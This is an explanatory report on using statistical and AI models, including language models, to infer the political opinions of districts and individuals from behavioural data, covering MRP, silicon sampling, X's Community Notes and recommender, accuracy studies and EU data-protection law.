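# Inferring the political opinions of groups with AI: harm, consent and law

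## What does it mean to infer a group's opinions?

Political opinion inference is the practice of estimating what people think about public questions without asking them. It relies instead on behavioural traces, which are records of what people do, such as their posts, likes, purchases, viewing and location. Campaigns, advertisers and social scientists use statistical and AI models to estimate the opinions of a district, an age group or a market segment from these records. The practice became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built voter profiles from Facebook data, but it also has more ordinary uses, such as academic research.

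Suppose a firm wants to know what the adults of one district think of a proposed charge for driving into the city centre. It buys two years of card purchases, collects public posts from accounts that seem to belong to residents, and trains a model on data from people elsewhere whose views it already knows. The model estimates that 49% of the district's adults support the charge. No resident has answered a question, and few know the firm did this.

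Researchers have come close to this. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, sampled social media accounts that had posted about the two main candidates before the 2020 US presidential election. They used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read each account's posts and fill in something like a survey form with the user's likely demographic traits and vote. Human raters tended to agree with the model about the users' characteristics. The researchers then matched the accounts to figures on the make-up of the population and estimated each candidate's share of the vote by state.

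### Estimating, labelling and acting

The 49% is a group estimate, which describes the district as a whole but not what any one resident thinks. An attributed label assigns an opinion, or a probability of holding it, to a particular person because of a group that person belongs to or resembles. For example, a label might say that a particular resident is 70% likely to support the charge. Acting on an estimate or a label is a further step, such as when a campaign sends an advert, a canvasser visits one house and skips the next, or an employer turns down an applicant.

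People often treat the three as one, partly because the same model can do all of them. Their order can also differ from the one just given. Cerina and Duch labelled accounts first and then added up the labels, while a campaign may start with a figure for a district and apply it to the residents.

An accurate estimate of a group's opinion does not guarantee accurate labels for its members. If a model's only errors are marking 100 supporters of the charge as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, the district total is exactly right, but 200 people are labelled wrongly. Errors also arise when a group estimate is used to label individuals. If 70% of retired homeowners support the charge and a campaign marks all of them as supporters, it mislabels three in ten, even if the 70% estimate is exactly right.

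Language models have made labelling easier. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that the models could detect people's political leaning from online discussions that were not overtly political, without training on earlier data about those users. Its authors warn that this exposes even careful people who post nothing political to microtargeting, the practice of showing different political messages to narrow audiences chosen using data about them.

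A developer typically trains a model on users who state their politics and then applies it to users who do not. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues that such a model finds regularities in whatever data are available, and that a regularity does not measure political orientation unless the analyst committed beforehand to an account of what political orientation is and why these data bear on it. A forecaster can reply that a model needs no theory if it keeps matching known answers on new cases. This reply seems persuasive for totals, since an election eventually checks a forecast of the vote, but hardly anyone checks the label on a single resident.

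Acting on a group does not require a label either. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data ethics, gives an example from public health in her chapter of Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot's *Group Privacy* (2017). In an epidemic, authorities can use mobile phone records to pick out the commuters on one transport line as possible carriers, without knowing their names. This gives the authorities a reason to confine the whole group, whether or not its members are infected. Similarly, a party might see the 49% figure and stop campaigning in the district, or a legislator might see it and change a vote. Some of these uses are benign, and some are what representative government is for. The American data journalist G. Elliott Morris, who publishes opinion estimates for congressional districts, recommends them to campaigns and public affairs firms that want to find legislators out of step with their voters.

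### Three kinds of group

Who could object to an inference depends on what sort of group it concerns. Organised groups, such as trade unions, political parties and churches, have members who know that they belong, and usually officers who can answer a claim about what the members think. Lanah Kammourieh and her co-authors, in another chapter of the book that Taylor and colleagues edited, call self-aware groups like these "active". Many organised groups have legal personality, and the law gives some of them, such as unions, rights in their own name.

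Demographic categories, such as women over 60 or people of one ethnicity, have no membership list or officers. Most people know their age group and sex, and associations may campaign on behalf of a category, but nobody has a mandate from everyone in it. The law mostly protects these people as individuals, by forbidding others to treat them worse because of their category. Some categories are recognized only by outsiders. Kammourieh and her co-authors mention populations that officials class as vulnerable, whose members do not necessarily think of themselves as a group.

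An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a model puts together because their data are alike. Such groups are common in advertising. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) lists audiences including "rollercoaster romantics", "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests" and people "receptive to emotional messaging", and notes that members may not realise such a grouping exists. Kammourieh and her co-authors describe several ways in which these groups form. An analyst may pick one characteristic, such as a pattern of telephone use, and search a database for everybody who shows it, or may specify nothing and let software find clusters. Software may also form a group as an intermediate step without the analyst noticing, so a decision can affect a group that nobody knows exists.

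Real cases do not always fit one kind. In response to a freedom of information request, New York City's taxi regulator released records of every taxi trip made in 2013, with the licence numbers disguised. By comparing the gaps between trips with Muslim prayer times, users of the data could infer with some accuracy which drivers were devout Muslims. The drivers knew their own religion, but had no reason to think that anybody's files grouped them as "drivers who stop at prayer times". "Black Twitter", the loose network of users who discussed Black experience on the platform now called X, is even harder to classify. Marketing agencies and news organisations tried to work out who belonged to it, and US government agencies tried to track users connected with Black Lives Matter protests. But a person who uses a hashtag once may be declaring an identity or only expressing sympathy, and the attempts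 often included people who were not part of the network.

In their introduction, Taylor and colleagues draw the radical conclusion that, because groups are fluid, they are never simply there to be found. Somebody chooses a property, and that choice determines who belongs. Someone looking for children on a bus will pick out a different set of passengers from someone looking for pensioners entitled to a discount. On this view, the technology that profiles a group also creates it. That describes the rollercoaster romantics very well, but it is less convincing for a union, whose members joined before any analyst looked for them. Li's (2017) *Book review* of the same volume lists the contrasts its editors ended with, including self-proclaimed or framed by others, aware or unaware, and stable or fluid. The three kinds used here are a coarser version of that list, and they leave aside whether a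 group can have its own claim to privacy.

### The comparison with a poll

Opinion polls also produce group estimates, and most people accept them. Unlike people whose opinions are inferred, poll respondents choose to answer. The *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members to keep participation voluntary unless the law provides otherwise, and to let people withdraw or skip any question. Members also promise not to sell, raise funds or campaign under the guise of research.

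A poll also describes people who never agreed to take part. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, sampled 5,854 members of its standing panel in February 2026, and 5,119 (87%) responded. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later dropped out, is 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on known benchmarks, and reports the result as the views of US adults, with a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. With more than 250 million adults in the country, each respondent represents roughly 50,000 people on average. People who ignored the invitation are represented by respondents who resemble them.

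So inference about people who never agreed to it is an old and respectable practice, and anyone who objects to the 49% on that ground alone has to object to polling as well. Inferring opinions when nobody answers does differ from polling, but in a more specific way.

People whose opinions are inferred rather than asked for lose the chance to refuse. Someone who declines a poll keeps their own answer out of it, even if the result still describes people like them. A shopper whose purchases are fed into a model has no such choice. AAPOR's rules are less extensive for this kind of research. Its definition of opinion research covers the analysis of social media posts, and members who analyse them must disclose where the posts came from and whether they used AI. For records that someone else collected earlier for another purpose, however, the code refers researchers to the law and to the rules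 of the "data owners", the organisations that supply the records.

The evidence also differs, because a poll respondent knowingly answers the question, while a purchase is not about the driving charge and the model has to supply the link. Defenders of the method regard this as an advantage. The data scientist Shay Horovitz, in *How AI could predict your vote before you leave home*, an opinion piece published in The Jerusalem Post in August 2026, argues that polls catch a single moment, that some people refuse and others give the answer they think respectable, and that the wording and order of questions can tilt the result. Traces, he argues, accumulate over months or years and reflect what people do. He concedes that this approach has its own biases and errors. A cumulative response rate of 3% shows that refusals are a serious concern, although weighting is meant to correct for them.

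Surveys and traces also differ in reach. Pew's 5,119 respondents support statements about the country and its larger groups, and AAPOR members promise not to disclose, without permission, anything that would identify a participant. Traces are very numerous and already tied to an account, a card or a telephone, so whoever holds them can move from estimating a group's opinions to labelling individuals with little extra effort.

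Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew Research Center, adds in the center's *Q&A* that polls give the public a voice by letting leaders hear what hardships people face and what they want done. She is criticizing silicon sampling, in which a researcher asks a language model to answer a survey as if it were people of given demographics, without questioning or observing any particular person. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports a Pew experiment in which these artificial respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. AAPOR now tells its members not to use the words "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Kennedy's point about voice applies less clearly to traces, since they do come from the people concerned, although people buying groceries aren't trying to tell their representative anything.

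### Personal data, consent and anonymisation

Three legal terms recur in the debate, and in EU law they come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy statute. One is personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A purchase record with a name on it is personal data, and so is one with only a loyalty-card number if somebody can trace the number to its owner. The statement that 49% of a district supports a charge is not personal data on its own, because it relates to no one in particular. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep this definition in their negotiating position on a package of changes to the Union's digital laws.

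The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a natural person, including the prediction of preferences, interests or behaviour. The attributed label closely fits this definition. A group estimate falls outside it, although the firm may well process personal data to produce one. Data that reveal political opinions get stricter protection as special category data.

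ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* summarises consent under the GDPR as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. A shopper who signs up for a loyalty card has hardly consented to a forecast of their politics, which the form never mentioned. But consent plays a limited role in continental European data protection, as Taylor and colleagues note, and the law also gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data. An organisation can therefore act lawfully without consent, which leaves open the moral question of whether it should have asked.

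Anonymisation means removing the link between data and people. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* and opened them to public consultation. Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the answer may vary from one holder to another. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), explains that anonymity depends on who has the data and what they can realistically do with them. If a supermarket passes card numbers and purchases to the firm in the opening example but keeps the list of names, the same file may be personal data for the supermarket and anonymous for the firm.

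All three terms apply to individual people, but the district as a whole has no loyalty card data of its own and cannot give consent. The rest of this report therefore asks who is harmed and who consents. The harm could fall on a resident who is labelled wrongly, a resident whose correct label reveals an opinion they had kept private, or the whole district when a party acts on the figure. Consent is difficult because a resident who pays in cash and never posts online has contributed no data to the estimate and has none to withhold, yet the 49% figure describes them too.

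## How do models turn behaviour into estimates of public opinion?

A firm that wants to know what a district's residents think of a driving charge, without asking them, has four main methods. It can learn from volunteers who disclose both their behaviour and their views, relate figures for whole areas or categories of people, have a language model label people from their posts, or have a language model answer the question in the residents' place. Analysts often combine these methods, and most combinations end by weighting each type of resident by its share of the population. Software built for other purposes can also encode people's political positions, and the clearest evidence of this comes from the social network X.

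### Learning from volunteers

Suppose 2,000 people in other towns tell the firm whether they support a charge like this one, and also let it see their card purchases. The firm fits a model that gives each kind of purchase a weight. Everyone's score might start at −0.1, with a monthly bus pass adding 0.8 and regular petrol purchases subtracting 0.6. A standard formula called the logistic function turns the score into a probability. Someone who buys a bus pass but no petrol scores 0.7, a 67% chance of supporting the charge, while someone who regularly buys petrol but has no bus pass scores −0.7, or 33%. The firm then applies the same weights to every cardholder in the district, though none of them volunteered any information.

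A careful analyst first tests the weights on volunteers whose answers were not used to set them. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. Answers to some survey questions took the place of the purchases described above. The researchers trained a model on four fifths of the respondents, about 960 people, predicted the views of the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted everyone's views. A good result shows that the weights work for other volunteers, but the firm wants to know about people who did not volunteer, and they may differ in ways that purchase records don't show.

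Politicians can replace volunteers because their views are already public. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) explains how one French dataset places 494,065 X users on a left-right scale in this way. The researchers who built the dataset selected users who followed at least three members of parliament, and assumed that people tend to follow politicians close to their own position. Their model gives every user and politician a position. The chance that a user follows a politician falls as the distance between their positions grows, after accounting for how many accounts the user follows and how popular the politician is. A fitting procedure adjusts the positions until the predicted follows resemble the real ones.

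At that point the positions have no political meaning, and the left could be at either end. The researchers aligned them with a survey in which political scientists had rated the parties, so that 0 marks the leftmost party and 10 the rightmost. No user in the dataset had to state an opinion. However, following a politician is weaker evidence of someone's views than a stated opinion, because journalists and opponents follow politicians too.

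### Figures for areas and categories

Analysts can also relate one set of totals to another without using individual records. In 2017 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues ran image-recognition software over 50 million Google Street View pictures from 200 American cities and identified the make, model and year of the cars. They did not need to know who owned any car or how the owner had voted, because they related the mix of cars in each area to census figures and to the votes cast in each precinct, the small unit in which American officials report results. They found that a city with more sedans than pickup trucks would probably vote Democratic.

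A rule like this describes cities, so it gives poor grounds for labelling a driver. If precincts with many pickups vote Republican, the Republican voters may be the pickup owners or their neighbours, and the totals look the same either way.

When a survey has too few respondents in a place, statisticians can use a related method called multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in political science for estimating opinion in units such as states and municipalities. The regression uses a larger survey, usually a national one, to estimate what share of each type of person holds the opinion. It is "multilevel" because its estimates for types with few respondents also draw on data from similar types. If the survey reached only five older graduates and all five supported the charge, the model would estimate support among older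 graduates at below 100%, closer to the figures for other older people and other graduates.

Poststratification then combines the types:

estimate = Σ Nⱼ πⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people of type j in the area, usually from the census, and πⱼ is the estimated share of them who hold the opinion. Σ means the sum over all types.

Suppose the district has 10,000 adults of four types, and the firm has found 500 of their social media accounts. For simplicity, assume that the account holders of each type support the charge at the same rate as other residents of that type.

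| Type | Residents | Support | Supporters | Accounts found | Supporters among accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 250 | 175 |
| Young non-graduates | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 | 100 | 50 |
| Older graduates | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 100 | 60 |
| Older non-graduates | 4,000 | 35% | 1,400 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 49% | 4,900 | 500 | 302.5 |

Support among the accounts is 302.5 out of 500, or 60.5%, but young graduates make up half the accounts and only a fifth of the district. Using the census counts in the formula lowers the estimate to 4,900 out of 10,000, or 49%, which is just short of a majority. In this estimate, each young graduate's account represents 8 residents and each older non-graduate's account represents 80.

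The district estimate therefore depends heavily on 50 accounts. If they happened to show 45% support among older non-graduates instead of 35%, the estimate would rise to 53%, reversing the majority. The multilevel model reduces this risk by also using data from similar types of people. However, *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (2022) warns that if the model pulls a small group's estimate too strongly towards those of similar groups, the estimate will stay wrong.

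The formula also needs the number of people in each combination of traits. Suppose the census reported only that the district has 5,000 young adults and 3,000 graduates, but not how many people are both. The number of young graduates could then be anything from zero to 3,000, and the estimate could be anywhere from 50% down to 48.5%. The range of estimates is narrow here, but it would widen if age and education interacted more strongly.

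MRP can produce a figure for a district where the survey reached nobody, because the model needs only the district's census table and the patterns it found among respondents elsewhere. Supporters see this as its main attraction. The forecasting site Silver Bulletin leaves MRP results out of its polling averages. In its spring 2026 article *AI polls are fake polls*, the site objects to practitioners who describe these results as if they had collected fresh data in many states or districts.

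### Labelling people from their posts

A language model can estimate people's opinions without any volunteers to learn from. In their 2020 election study, Cerina and Duch gave an early OpenAI chat model the recent tweets of 4,459 users with at least ten tweets each, and in a second run those of 30,154 users with at least five. They used one prompt to ask for the user's state and another to have the model choose from fixed lists of answers for the user's sex, age, ethnicity, income, education, and past and present vote.

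The researchers shuffled the order of the questions because language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece affects what follows. Once a model has written that a user is highly educated, it is more likely to write "Democrat" next, whatever the tweets contain.

They then applied MRP to the labels, using a population table of 117,844 types of people defined by state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote. Many of the types are tiny. One row allots 0.06 of a person to Asian women over 65 in Wyoming who have a degree and a middling household income and did not vote in 2016. With only a few thousand accounts, the model can produce estimates for every type only by relying heavily on data from other types.

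In this procedure, the language model supplies both a person's opinion and the type to which the person belongs, so a mistake about education can distort the estimate even when the opinion is right. Suppose it marks 25 of the 100 older graduates in the driving-charge example as non-graduates. Support among people marked as older non-graduates rises from 35% to 43%, and since that type makes up 40% of the district, the estimate rises from 49% to 52%. The opposite mistake, marking 25 of the 50 older non-graduates as graduates, lowers the estimate only from 49% to 48.5%. Cerina and Duch's model mainly made the second kind of mistake, overstating education and income compared with human raters, though the size of the effect depends on the population.

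A different problem arises when people's opinions affect whether they post. The users Cerina and Duch studied had all tweeted about Trump or Biden, and people with strong preferences are presumably more likely to do that. Suppose supporters of the driving charge are twice as likely to post about it as opponents. Among older non-graduates, 35% support the charge, but supporters would make up 52% of those who post about it. Weighting cannot correct this, because it adjusts only the balance between types of people, and the distortion is within each type.

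Cerina and Duch add a correction for this to the regression. In the example, it would halve the odds of support among people who post, from 1.08 to 0.54, which brings the estimate from 52% back to 35%. The analyst needs an outside figure for how strongly opinion affects whether people post, because the posts do not contain it.

An untrained model saves the cost of recruiting volunteers. Ku and colleagues found that the best language model they tried, with no labelled examples, came within about six percentage points of the model trained on 960 respondents. However, each prompt helped the language model by including the real person's answers to 28 other questions and the overall distribution of answers in the population.

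### Silicon sampling

Silicon sampling has a language model answer survey questions as imagined people, without using the residents' behaviour. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) describe a current version in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. The researcher writes a short description of an imagined person, such as a woman in her thirties who lives in the United States. The prompt combines this description with an instruction, a survey question with its possible answers, and up to three of the imagined person's earlier answers. The model picks an answer, and the researcher repeats this for each question. Kumagae and Kaneko generated 100 imagined people for every combination of traits, and each answered 100 questions. They varied the wording and order of the questions because models can be sensitive to both.

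To estimate support for the driving charge, the firm would generate a batch of residents of each of the four types and take the share of each batch who say yes as πⱼ. It would then use the census counts in the MRP formula as before. The make-up of the district would still come from the census, but the language model would supply all the opinions.

The descriptions of the imagined people can come from real individuals or from group totals. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), gave the model GPT-3 thousands of backstories from real participants in American surveys, so each imagined person was based on a real one. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) instead drew each of eight traits separately, at random, according to its share in the group. This requires only group totals, but it loses the connections between traits. In the driving-charge district,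 half the adults are young and 30% are graduates, so separate draws would make 15% of the profiles young graduates, when the true share is 20%.

Even when the profiles are drawn from group totals, the method keeps some link to real people, because the language model learned from a large amount of text that people wrote. Some of those people may be residents of the district, although nobody can trace a simulated answer back to a particular author.

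According to *AI polls are fake polls*, the American firm Aaru simulates people and gives them the news they would be likely to read, while the British firm Electric Twin uses its customers' own data and averages predictions from several models and prompts. Key (2026) reports in the New Statesman article *It's kind of like magic* that the research company Prime Radiant is building a tool for a British mayoral election that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. Suggesting topics for a single street comes close to attributing political opinions to the people who live there, even if the firm holds no record of any of them.

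Critics object that the procedure gathers no new information. The Silver Bulletin article describes it as a model that predicts what a poll would find, which makes it more like an election forecast than a poll. The site's founder, Nate Silver, adds that pollsters can detect a shift of opinion in a group they rarely reach, such as young Black men who voted for Trump, only by contacting its members.

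Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, largely accepts the distinction and compares polls and simulations to different tools in a toolbox. He also argues that simple academic versions are a poor guide to what a well-funded system can do. This is a fair point about the published tests, but outsiders can't assess the commercial systems in the same way. In one such published test, Kumagae and Kaneko found that many real respondents had no close match among the simulated ones. Demographic traits may also predict answers poorly. In Ku and colleagues' Taiwanese data, a trained model given only those traits did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

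### Political positions as a by-product

These methods are all meant to estimate opinion, but models with other purposes can come to contain the same information because opinions affect so much of what people do online. People on the left tend to follow some of the same journalists, share some of the same articles and object to some of the same claims. A system that predicts behaviour by placing similar users close together will therefore tend to separate left from right, even if nobody gives it political labels.

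Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, shows how this works. Users who join the programme write notes under posts they consider misleading, and other members rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so the software has to estimate who usually disagrees with whom. It does this from the ratings alone. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

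predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software sets all these numbers so that the predictions fit the actual ratings, which count as 1, 0.5 or 0. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and two raters of average leniency have positions of 0.5 and −0.5. A note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a position of 0.8 gets a predicted rating of 1.0 from the first rater and 0.2 from the second. X keeps this note hidden because it requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40. A note with a helpfulness of 0.45 and a position of zero gets a predicted rating of 0.95 from both raters, and X displays it.

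The fitting also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for leniency and helpfulness than for positions. As a result, the model explains ratings by shared viewpoint wherever it can, and uses a note's general helpfulness only to explain what is left over.

The formula includes no information about politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025), Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti of France's national research centre tested whether the positions were political anyway. They took the 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025, dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and fitted the model to the remaining 133 million. They then compared the results with a separate left-right scale for 13 countries, which they had built from data on the members of parliament people follow.

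In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats fell on the other. Raters at one end of the scale tended to find notes helpful under left-leaning accounts and unhelpful under right-leaning ones, and raters at the other end did the reverse. Across the 13 countries, ordering two notes from opposite sides of zero by the political positions of the posts' authors gave the right order about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

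The software finds whatever division best predicts the ratings, and in most countries that is close to the main political one. The scale can reflect more than left-right differences, as in Japan and Brazil, where it also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, found a second line of disagreement that a single scale cannot represent.

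Other researchers already use these positions as political labels. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) classed raters as left if their number was below −0.15, right if it was above 0.15, and neutral if it was in between. Those raters had only rated some notes. X has a good reason to hold this information, because without a measure of viewpoint it could not tell a note supported across political lines from one popular within a single camp.

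### The direction in X's recommender

Community Notes depends on identifying who disagrees with whom, but X's "Who to follow" panel, which suggests accounts to users, does not. According to X's publications, the system represents each account by 256 numbers, which give its position in a 256-dimensional space. It scores a possible suggestion by multiplying the two accounts' numbers pair by pair and adding the results, with an adjustment for the type of link. Training sets the numbers so that high scores go with real links, such as one account following another. Engineers do not decide what each number means.

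Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had no access to X's numbers, so they reconstructed them. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser plug-in that sent the researchers more than 2.5 million suggestions X had shown the volunteers. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, for a total of 26,509 accounts including the volunteers' own. They then searched for the 256 numbers per account that best reproduced the suggestions and the pattern of who followed whom. To test the reconstruction, they mixed suggestions they had held back with 100 accounts that X had not suggested. The reconstruction ranked a real suggestion first 72.5% of the time.

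The French dataset described earlier gave left-right positions for 8,249 of the accounts. The researchers looked for a direction in the space, meaning a fixed set of 256 weights that turns an account's numbers into a single score. They chose the direction whose scores best matched the left-right positions, and the correlation was 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so many weights to adjust, some match would appear by chance, so they also shuffled the positions at random among the accounts. Only one shuffle in a hundred gave a correlation above about 0.19.

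The same search found directions for age (0.562) and gender (0.384), but these were weaker and pointed elsewhere in the space, so the left-right direction was not simply measuring age or gender. After finding the left-right direction with 8,249 accounts, the researchers could use it to score all 26,509. This is the volunteer method with followers of politicians in place of volunteers.

Some of the match is to be expected, because the left-right positions and much of the reconstruction both come from whom people follow. The volunteers leaned left and tended to be men over 35, and the plug-in recorded only what X displayed in a browser. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that X's real system uses more signals than they had, including likes and shares, so if their signals are enough to learn political positions, the full system can learn them too. A second experiment gives this some support. In *How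 do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a basic recommender on the content that nearly 40,000 X users had shared. The recommender also arranged the users from left to right, independently of age and gender.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the left-right direction in a space of 256 dimensions affects what users see. Their experiment bears on the objection that such a direction is not an opinion about anyone until somebody finds and names it. They deleted the left-right component from the 256 numbers that represent each account. If politics were the first of those numbers, this would mean setting it to zero for every account. Traces of the same information can survive in other directions, so they searched again after each deletion and repeated the step until no direction matched left-right positions better than chance. They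 then generated 50 suggestions for each user with the original numbers and 50 with the altered ones.

The altered suggestions covered a wider range of political positions, with an increase of 0.477 standard deviations, which is usually considered a moderate effect. The topics the suggested accounts posted about stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1, as did the match between users' interest in news and that of the accounts suggested to them. Removing the left-right direction also changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute tested. So in the reconstruction, political information affected which accounts appeared in the panel, whether or not anyone had looked for it.

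The tested method may not work as a remedy. The experiment ran on the researchers' reconstruction, and no X user saw the altered suggestions. People may not want to follow the new accounts even if they cover similar topics, and the altered numbers carried 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had made. It is also unclear whether more varied suggestions are good for users, since some studies find that exposure to opposing views can increase hostility between political camps.

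A platform that wanted to copy the procedure would also have to estimate the politics of thousands of its users to find the direction. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) proposes instead that the platform train the system so that it cannot predict the leanings of politicians and parties, whose positions are public. The platform would then not have to label any ordinary users.

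## How accurate are the inferences, and for which groups do they fail?

Language models can now estimate the vote in an American election about as well as some pollsters. Among people who write a lot online, they can also correctly tell Democrats from Republicans roughly seven or eight times in ten. They do worse with groups that have recently changed their minds, people who are unlike the typical member of their group, and rare opinions. Even with perfect group estimates, labelling every resident of the driving-charge district by type would get 39% of them wrong.

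### Labelling individuals

In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that a model trained on volunteers' Facebook Likes could predict private traits, including political leaning. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* gives the clearest measure so far of how well language models predict political leaning without being trained on volunteers' data.

The researchers needed people whose politics they already knew. On Debate.org, a site where two users argue for and against a proposition, 3,511 debaters had stated their party in their profiles, and almost equal numbers were Republicans and Democrats. Reddit users do not state a party, so the researchers sampled 1,000 commenters from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and labelled them by forum. They included only users whose average comment score was not negative. To check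 the labels, five people read samples of the comments and guessed each user's side. The majority guess matched the forum label 92% of the time.

GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, then read what the users had written elsewhere. For each text, the model chose a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers got the best results when they set each user's final label by a vote among only that user's highest-confidence texts.

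The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican, and recall is the share of Republicans whom the model labels Republican. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The researchers average the two parties' scores, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect labelling gives 1.

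GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit using text outside the "Politics" category. If the errors fall evenly on both parties, it labeled about 685 and 799 of every 1,000 users correctly, compared with 500 for a coin toss. Political text raised the scores to 0.750 and 0.829.

The "outside politics" category still contains political argument, since it includes religion, economics and health, where users argue about abortion and the minimum wage. Religious debates alone gave a score of 0.742, nearly as high as political ones, while sport, music, fashion and films were less revealing. The researchers repeated the test after removing any text that a separate classifier flagged as political, and the models still did well. Some of the words useful for prediction were cultural, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

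Both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones now exist, so a firm could probably score higher today with the same users. But these users were easy cases. All of them had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the models had only two answers to choose from. A real district also contains independents, people who rarely vote and people who never post, and the test gives little evidence of how accurate the models would be for them. The test covered only American politics and English text.

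### Estimating an election

Group estimates are easiest to check against an election. Cerina and Duch (Royal Society Open Science, March 2026) compared their estimates for the 2020 US presidential election with the result in each state. They used the margin, which is the Republican share of the vote minus the Democratic share. If a candidate wins a state by 4 points but was estimated to lose by 2, the error is 6 points. They combined the state errors using the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

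They also gave a range for each state that should have contained the true margin 90% of the time. The figures below all come from the same statistical model with different input data, except for the FiveThirtyEight forecast in the last row.

| Source of data | Error in state margins | States inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled by a language model, at least 10 tweets per user | 6 points | 65% |
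| Posts labelled by a language model, at least 5 tweets per user | 10 points | 14% |
| Posts labelled by human raters | 11 points | 47% |
| Survey of paid online workers | 9 points | 84% |
| American National Election Studies, a large academic survey | 3 points | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 points | 88% |

The best estimate from posts came within a point of FiveThirtyEight, then the best-known American forecasting site, and beat the estimate that used human labels. The 5-tweet run included nearly seven times as many users, but the language model had less text about each, and the error rose to 10 points. Its uncertainty ranges also became so narrow that they missed the result in 86% of states.

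The estimates from posts also rely on ordinary polls. To correct for who chooses to post, Cerina and Duch used FiveThirtyEight's national polling averages. Their model also included each state's 2012 and 2016 results. Past results are a strong guide. Shifting every state's 2016 margin by the true national swing would have given an error of 3 points, although nobody knows that swing before the vote.

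The researchers had no record of how individual users voted, so they could only compare the language model's labels with those of human raters. Among the 2,860 users whom both assigned to either Biden or Trump, the labels matched for 97%. But of the 354 users whom the human raters expected not to vote, the model labelled only 71 as non-voters. The model also overstated income, and in a sample of 1,000 accounts it would put about 590 more people in the top bracket than human raters would.

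For the 2024 election, Cerina (2025) tried to reduce the skew earlier, when choosing whom to study. Cerina's method, PoSSUM, polls X users by analysing the text and pictures in their posts. Half of the search effort went to posts naming the candidates, and the rest went to trending topics, often sport or concerts, to reach people who seldom discuss politics. GPT-4o removed accounts that did not belong to a real person in the United States and filled a quota for each type of voter. It then estimated each remaining user's traits and vote, and scored how much of each answer was guesswork.

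Cerina ran five such polls between August and October. The model's training ended in October 2023, before Kamala Harris became a candidate, so it could not have memorised the result. Cerina and Duch (2024) also published the first two sets of estimates before the vote, in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*.

The final poll, based on about 1,050 users, predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. Most states vote the same way each time, so copying the 2020 result would have given 45. The poll's correct predictions in five of the six states that changed sides are better evidence of its accuracy.

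The margins were less accurate, with an error of 7.3 points across all the states and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Much of the difference arises because the multilevel model pulls each state towards the average, so strongly Republican states look less Republican than they are and strongly Democratic states look less Democratic. Only 61% of the results fell inside the 90% ranges.

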